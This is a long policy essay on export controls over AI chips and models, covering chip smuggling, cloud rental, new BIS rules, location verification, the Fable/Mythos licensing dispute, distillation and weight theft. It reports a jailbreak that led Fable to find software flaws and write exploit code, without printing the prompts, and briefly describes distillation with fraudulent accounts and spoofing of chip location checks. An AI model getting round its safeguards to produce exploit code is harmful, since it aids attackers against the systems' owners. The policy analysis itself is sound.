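Customs records can help detect smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs and less reason to mislead Chinese customs. But trade figures also differ for legitimate reasons, and Malaysia may have recorded some of the servers as exports to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also not contain AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern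 is consistent with smuggling.

An older estimate, in a CNAS working paper (2025), draws partly on 132 listings for controlled chips found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have. Using other reports as well, it estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

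Rented computing power is harder to estimate than smuggling because no chips go missing. A May 2026 essay, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and removing what the leading American AI developers have reserved leaves about 9 million for rent. That is an upper bound because it assumes Chinese customers rent all of them. The essay's lower bound is 670,000, and its author thinks the true number is close to that. The essay also cites an estimate of about 1 million from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

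If the low figures are right, Chinese companies rent about as much computing power as smugglers have brought into China, or somewhat more. Both amounts are of the same order of magnitude as the 879,000 chips BIS approved for legal sale to China.

### What prosecutors have proved

Courts have confirmed only a small part of this diversion. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the Texas company Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or less than 2 percent of the diversion that Epoch AI counts as documented.

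Another case has yet to be tested in court. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, houses them in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and sells computing power to Chinese companies. That business was legal, but investigators want to know whether some of the chips also went to China.

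The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to run the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) also reports. The two departments promised in their statement to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not yet an accusation.

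Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. In November, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) adds that the ministry did not consider the companies cleared. Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

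A census of the chips could do much to settle whether any are missing, because their serial numbers can be checked against those in the racks. The count would be more convincing if a government did it. Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia totaled about $12 billion, according to press reports, so even a small missing share would be a lot of chips.

The case also shows how legal renting can hide smuggling. A company with large Chinese cloud customers has a legitimate reason to order tens of thousands of chips. Neither Nvidia nor an export officer can tell from the order whether all of them will stay in Malaysia.

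### The rules of 2023 and 2026

The US government dealt with subsidiaries first. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips, wherever they are going, to any company that is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, for example, could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company that had not needed one.

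In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using or servicing chips they already had, but it took no action on rented computing power.

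BIS could already restrict the rental of computing power abroad by attaching conditions to chip export licences. It had not done so, and the Carnegie Endowment's explanation is that officials probably didn't yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

That changed with the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre in Malaysia or Norway if it knows that the centre provides that much computing power to Chinese companies. Some press accounts get this wrong. For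 example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s or 334 B200s. If the 300 servers that the Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia each held eight chips as fast as the H200, their combined TPP was about 38 million, three times the limit. Morrison Foerster points out that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

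The threshold is much better suited to slowing commercial AI development than to slowing military adaptation of existing models. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on Nvidia H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. An H800 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. A customer with 757 H200s, just under the limit, could therefore supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months. V3 is well behind today's best models, and 757 chips would be far too few to train one of them, but that is still more than an army is likely to need to adapt an existing model.

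The rule also applies when the use of chips changes after delivery. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator has to get a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies, because officials will decide applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what users of online shops and social media see. ByteDance needs many chips for its recommender systems, and a data centre operator may find it hard to confirm that none of them are used to train a language model at other times.

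Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries or Macau. A cloud company that used to check only a credit card must now find out who owns a customer's parent company.

The rule also addresses physical smuggling. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and the department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Officials would now review an order for Malaysia the size of Megaspeed's before the chips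 left, whereas in 2025 a buyer with no Chinese parent could usually receive them without a licence.

Unusually for the responsible agency, BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had more to do with diplomacy than with a gap in the law.

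### Inspectors and customer checks

BIS is a small agency. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. In its latest quarter, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $235 million about every five hours. Much of that revenue comes from sales inside the United States, but BIS also has to police other exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

The staff shortage is worst abroad. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers stationed overseas, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. An officer who visits a data centre can count servers and compare serial numbers with the seller's records. But the host government has to allow the visit, as Singapore did with Megaspeed, and the owner can move the servers the week after. More than two years after the Commerce Department opened the Megaspeed case, the US government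 has not announced a result.

Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep smuggling. In October, the asking price for an H200 server in mainland China was about four times what its chips would cost in legal trade. Export controls are meant to raise costs, but the markup also funds many front companies.

Most of the checking therefore falls to sellers and cloud companies, which lose revenue when they turn a customer away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import chips, and predicts that any serious limit on it will need checks like those that banks perform on new customers. Banks have done these checks for decades, but clients with good legal advice still launder money through them. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can cut off a customer at once if the customer's answers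 turn out to be false. It can also see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, though usually not what they are computing.

Customer checks should work best on Alibaba or ByteDance, which are easy to identify and want large, stable contracts. They will work less well on a small company that rents 500 chips for a military institute without disclosing it. Even if the operator discovers the connection, 500 H200s are below the November threshold, although other rules about military users may still apply.

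### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a seller or the government find out whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. The version that most proposals favour relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key that is hard to extract. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the time puts a limit on how far away it can be:

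maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't exceed the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A chip that is actually in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water, should easily reply in time. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up.

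This would help most with the shortage of inspectors. They could skip the thousands of chips that respond on time and visit the sites where chips have stopped responding. Chips can also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a fault, a firewall or an owner who keeps the whole data centre offline for security, so the method would only produce leads that someone would still have to follow up.

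The more serious technical objection is that a skilled attacker might extract the key, so that a small device in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A well-equipped state laboratory may be able to do this for one chip, but doing it for tens of thousands would be slow and expensive unless the attacker found a flaw common to all of them. Slowing attackers in this way is a fairly good result for a policy that aims at delay.

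Buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products contained any backdoor or kill switch. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, and one that reports only a rough distance reveals little about the owner's work. Customers in other countries may still worry, and competitors will encourage them to. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since developed its own location software, but it is optional and smugglers will not install it.

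Even a perfect location check would not detect renting. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, would pass the check even if a Chinese company rented it all day.

### Bills in Congress

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have location verification before export and sellers to report signs of diversion. In mid-November 2026, ABC News still listed a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips among the bills that senators were pursuing.

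Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, passed the House in January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not passed it.

The bill overlaps with the November rule but would add to it. The rule depends on chips being exported or transferred to data centres abroad, so it appears not to cover an American data centre that rents American chips to a Chinese company. The bill is meant to bring some of that renting under export law. It would also give BIS explicit authority over remote access, while lawyers dispute parts of the new rule. Morrison Foerster, for example, considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute. BIS can suspend its own rule in a trade negotiation, as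 it did with the Affiliates Rule, and the bill as the House passed it would let the agency decide how to use its new power.

Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

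## Export controls on AI models

To decide whether an AI model needs an export licence, exporters have to ask what its developer made it for, who will use it and whether it is already public, because export law has no numerical threshold for models like the total processing performance (TPP) threshold for chips. Most general-purpose models need no licence under these tests. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of them anyway, based on a novel reading of the law, and lifted the restrictions within three weeks.

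### How the law reaches software and data

In a backgrounder for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann explains how existing export controls apply to AI. Many countries base their control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use items to control. The lists cover software and technology as well as goods. A model that a buyer can install and run counts as software. Technology means "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", which could include algorithms, training data and finished models.

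Software needs a licence if a control list describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A program written to steer a particular missile meets the second condition, but a spreadsheet that the missile's engineers happen to use does not.

Technology needs an export licence if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that puts it on the control list. Calculus doesn't meet this test, because engineers need it to design a missile but it isn't what gives the missile its range. Basic machine-learning algorithms usually aren't controlled either, because they go into almost every AI system. Training data is harder to classify, because the purpose of raw photographs is often unclear, but selecting and labelling them brings the collection closer to a particular use.

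Catch-all controls apply to items that are not on any control list. Under the international standard that Brockmann describes, they cover software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is not under a UN arms embargo. The United States has broader rules, including one on military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries.

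Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt. The exemption protects scientific publishing, and it also frees open-weight models.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, added entry 4E091 to the US export control list for the weights of closed general-purpose models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS deleted the entry in its rule of 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, so a frontier model's weights now need a licence only if another control applies.

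### Three cases

Suppose the American developer of a general chatbot wants to put a copy of the weights in a Japanese data centre. No entry on the export control list describes the model. The developer trained it to do thousands of things, so it isn't specially designed for a weapon. It might help an engineer who works on missiles, but it isn't what gives any missile its range. The developer still has to check the customer. It needs a licence if it knows that a Chinese military-intelligence unit will use the copy, but normally doesn't need one for a Japanese bank.

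Suppose instead that a company takes a free image-recognition network and trains it to pick out targets for an attack drone, using 50,000 thermal images in which its staff have labelled tanks and rocket launchers. The model is a military item because the drone is on the munitions list and the company modified the software for use in it. Exporting it normally requires a licence, even to a friendly country. The labelled images probably need one too if the drone's performance depends on them. The original network remains free. In the United States, the State Department would decide whether to grant the licences, because it handles military items and BIS handles dual-use ones.

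Arms makers often collect and label their own data, and Brockmann points out that this makes a model's purpose easier to establish. The purpose of off-the-shelf products is harder to establish. For example, a model that finds ships in satellite pictures could serve insurers, coastguards and navies without any change, so export controls could apply to it only because of the buyer or the intended use.

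An army might download an open-weight model and train it further on its own manuals and intelligence reports. Because the weights are public, the developer needed no licence to publish them and the army needs none to download them. The extra training takes place inside one country, so there is no export. The resulting model may well be a military item, but it would need a licence only if the army sent it abroad, and that licence would come from the army's own government. Foreign law can still restrict people who help the army. US rules, for example, limit what Americans may do to support Chinese military-intelligence bodies, even if the work involves no controlled item.

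Export-control law is strictest on specialised targeting models, which a competent army can often train for itself, and does least to restrict general open-weight models, which few armies could build.

Export controls are also harder to enforce on models than on chips. An engineer can email a model abroad or give a foreign colleague a password without going through customs, so investigators have to look for violations afterwards, with audits and digital forensics. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. Brockmann suggests that governments explain how they apply the two tests and say which uses should require a licence, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon.

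### The Fable and Mythos letters

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. An official told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

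Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way round the model's safeguards, for Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it cut off every user worldwide, as it announced that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

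Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send these letters without public consultation, and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, had set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release.

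The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that the flaws were minor and already known. Asked in July about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not needed to approve the letter.

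The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in calling the finding minor, but the company's account is specific enough to check. Anthropic says that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown did not keep this ability from a hostile army. A short pause could still have been sensible while officials found out whether the same technique gave access to more dangerous abilities.

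On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign staff, along with a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter did not mention Fable, so for four days Mythos 5 was back in limited use while Fable, the safer version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

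Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the export controls on both models, and Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Fortune (2026). Fable became available worldwide again the next day, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

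### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a user in Paris gets an answer from a model on a server in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia. Lawyers disagree about whether the developer has exported anything.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be trying to control. Of these, model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

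The second possibility is that the model's outputs are technology. An answer could qualify if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and the developer clearly does send answers abroad. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the developer's filters can't be trusted to catch them.

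The third and broadest theory is that access alone is an export. The government could argue that a foreign laboratory with enough access can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so selling access amounts to handing over the model. It can also cite its power under the Export Control Reform Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which Lutnick invoked in his letter. He also relied on the rule about military-intelligence users, who would plausibly want a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

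Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* collects the objections to treating access to a chatbot as an export. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. Its rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone could use such answers to distill the model.

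The BIS opinions that exempted rented computing power from export law also exempted remote use of software, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. These opinions were still on the BIS website when the law firm Mayer Brown published *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm adds that Congress would have little reason to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already control remote use. The military-intelligence rule covers named countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer.

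The objections seem stronger under current law, at least against a ban on all foreign access, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once service resumed, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. The November rule doesn't settle the question either, because BIS applied that licence requirement to the movement of chips into a data centre.

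Export controls on models can be effective even if BIS's authority is uncertain, because a developer that receives a letter restricting its model will probably comply before challenging it. In his July testimony, Kessler warned that BIS could still restrict the models of developers who bypass the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global. The next order might be narrower, since Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. Collecting citizenship would let a company keep serving Americans, but a foreign intelligence service can use an American's identity. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS publishes technical criteria for models of concern so that all developers face the same rule.

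### Open weights, distillation and theft

Even a lawful and well-aimed control on closed models has three large loopholes, and the largest is open-weight models. An army that can't use the best closed model can download the best open one, so the control delays it by roughly the time the open model lags behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, from a range of benchmarks, that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind.

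Open models may be close behind in programming but much further behind in finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, so an average lag can mislead. Anthropic's test of Kimi is little help in measuring the gap in hacking, since even Anthropic's own small model managed the same task. Mythos's hacking ability worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If one of those companies publishes such a model, American controls on Mythos will lose most of their value.

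Distillation helps to keep the gap small. A developer copying a closed model sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't get the weights and still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The original developer's monitoring doesn't carry over to the copy, and its safeguards may not either.

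In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's answers on a large scale to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could match the average of under 700 exchanges per account, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts to detect the copying. The figures come from a competitor of the three companies, and they don't show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

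Developers can slow distillation without export law. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that Fable 5 sends some requests that look like distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A copier whose requests are caught then trains on the weaker model's answers. The method fails when the requests look like ordinary work, and stricter detection will also mean worse answers for honest customers.

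Theft would be worse, because the thief would get the whole model at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours. Developers can limit outgoing traffic and the number of employees with access, which makes a theft slower and easier to notice.

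There is less evidence of theft than of the other leaks. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone with access leaked them, and they appeared on a public forum within about a week. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has done so, since a successful spy would not announce it. Governments take the risk seriously. In its November rule BIS listed "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of advanced AI. Chinese officials discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

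Export controls can do little to stop the theft of model weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. Governments can use the controls to punish an employee who carries weights abroad, but slowing military misuse through theft depends on the developer's own security.

### China's draft controls on models

The best open-weight models come from China, so Beijing has more influence over that leak than Washington does. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries on 16 October 2026, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November.

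The catalogue has two levels, prohibited and restricted. The ministries want to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to require a licence for exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A ministry spokesperson justified the controls partly by the danger that non-state groups could get hold of such technology and attack critical infrastructure, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

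The October draft would leave most overseas access to Chinese models unrestricted, although Reuters had reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones, including unreleased models. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A company that wanted to publish a restricted technology as open source would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as it filed the form. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk arrangements, such as hosting it on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud, would get automatic licences.

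Unlike Lutnick's letter, Beijing's draft would therefore control transfers of a model but not prompts sent to it. This is easier to enforce, because a company knows when it hands over a model but may not know who is prompting it. However, it does much less to limit misuse, since a foreign army can do a good deal of harm with a model it uses through a website.

Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register transfers of ownership and licences for use abroad, naming the recipient, the country and the intended use. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October.

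For now, the draft does little to slow the spread of open models. It does give Beijing a record of what Chinese companies send abroad and a licence that it could stop granting automatically. If Beijing did that, foreign armies and armed groups would wait longer for the next generation of Chinese models, though they would keep every model already published. China's own armed forces would face no comparable limit.

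### Openness and restriction

Much of the case for openness comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that finds a flaw lets the software's owner repair it. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings and thought the prompts were what "normal defenders would ask AI". She called the government's response an own goal. CEPA, another Washington think tank, concluded that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

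The episode gives foreign customers reason for caution, because a hospital or bank that relies on an American model can lose access to it in an evening. Customers can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers. If American restrictions push them towards Chinese open models, the United States loses revenue and information about how people use AI, while the armed forces it was worried about lose very little. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely and let small countries build on it without asking permission.

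The case for restriction starts from the fact that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and strengthen its filters, but no developer can do this once users run the weights themselves. BIS justified its November rule on the grounds that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber-espionage, and the Chinese ministry gave similar reasons for its draft.

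The two cases conflict less if one considers what a particular model adds. An army gains almost nothing from a newly released model that is no better than those it can already download. The June order looks weak for this reason, at least as far as the reported jailbreak goes. Restriction is much easier to justify for an ability that no open model has and that helps attackers more than defenders. Detailed help with a biological weapon is the clearest example, because defenders can't patch a population the way they patch software.

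Hacking is an intermediate case. Releasing a model like Mythos to defenders first lets them fix flaws before attackers can find them. The length of that head start depends on how soon someone, probably in China, publishes an equally good model.

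## Whether chip controls delay military AI

The United States uses chip controls to limit Chinese companies' compute, which partly determines how soon they can match American models. If the controls slow China's military, they do so mostly indirectly, by delaying the companies' models and therefore the military's access to them.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that controls leave a country with 1/k of the leader's compute, and that effective compute grows G-fold a year in both countries. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware, so a method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles it. The follower has today what the leader had L years ago, where G^L = k. Solving for L gives:

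delay in years = ln k ÷ ln G

If hardware grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, G is 13.5. With k = 10, the delay is then 2.30 ÷ 2.60, or about 0.9 years. These inputs are only illustrative.

Current figures lead to a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which makes k about 7.2. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. EA Crux Project's reference page *Compute & Hardware* reports that the compute used in training grows 4- to 5-fold a year. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of methods doubles every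 eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year.

| Annual growth in hardware | G, if methods improve 2.8-fold a year | Delay at k = 7.2 | Delay at k = 10 | Delay at k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (chips sold) | 7.1 | 12 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 3.3-fold (world capacity) | 9.3 | 11 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 4.5-fold (training runs) | 12.7 | 9 months | 11 months | 14 months |

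The efficiency estimate is the least certain input. Its published range is a doubling every 5 to 14 months, so the 12 months in the first row could be anywhere from 9 to 16.

Because the delay is logarithmic in compute, each halving of China's compute adds the same amount, about four months at a G of 7.1. Leaks also shorten the delay less than one might expect. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale would add about 44 percent to that, which would shorten the delay by a little over two months if they all arrived at once.

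Controls also cause only part of the gap that k measures. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American firms even without controls. If China would otherwise have had a third of America's compute (an invented figure), the controls raised k from 3 to 7.2 and account for about five of the twelve months.

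The formula covers training but not running a finished model, which also takes chips. A country that has caught up in training may still be able to run far fewer copies than the leader. The formula also assumes that the follower has to train its own models without help, but developers can distil foreign models and armies can download open ones. It also does not apply to military tasks that need only a small model.

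### How much compute China has

China's share looks even smaller in a count by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time. Neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

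The largest training runs need many chips in one place, and China is further behind on that measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million much faster ones. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much. Huawei's total for the year is about the same as the 879,000 chips that BIS approved, and delivering all of those on top of Huawei's output would have roughly doubled China's gain.

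Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and about another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chip-making machines, and SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Controls on machines and memory may therefore matter more in the long run than the better-known controls on finished chips.

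Smaller Chinese makers add somewhat to the country's supply of AI chips. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). But each maker's chips use different software, so a developer can't easily combine chips from several makers in one training run. They are more useful for running models and for small experiments.

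Chinese chips can train a large model. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found this feasible given the model's size and the memory limits Meituan described, with a final run of about 33 days. Outsiders can't confirm the claim, and LongCat performs well below the best models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for a training run on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

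### How far behind Chinese models are

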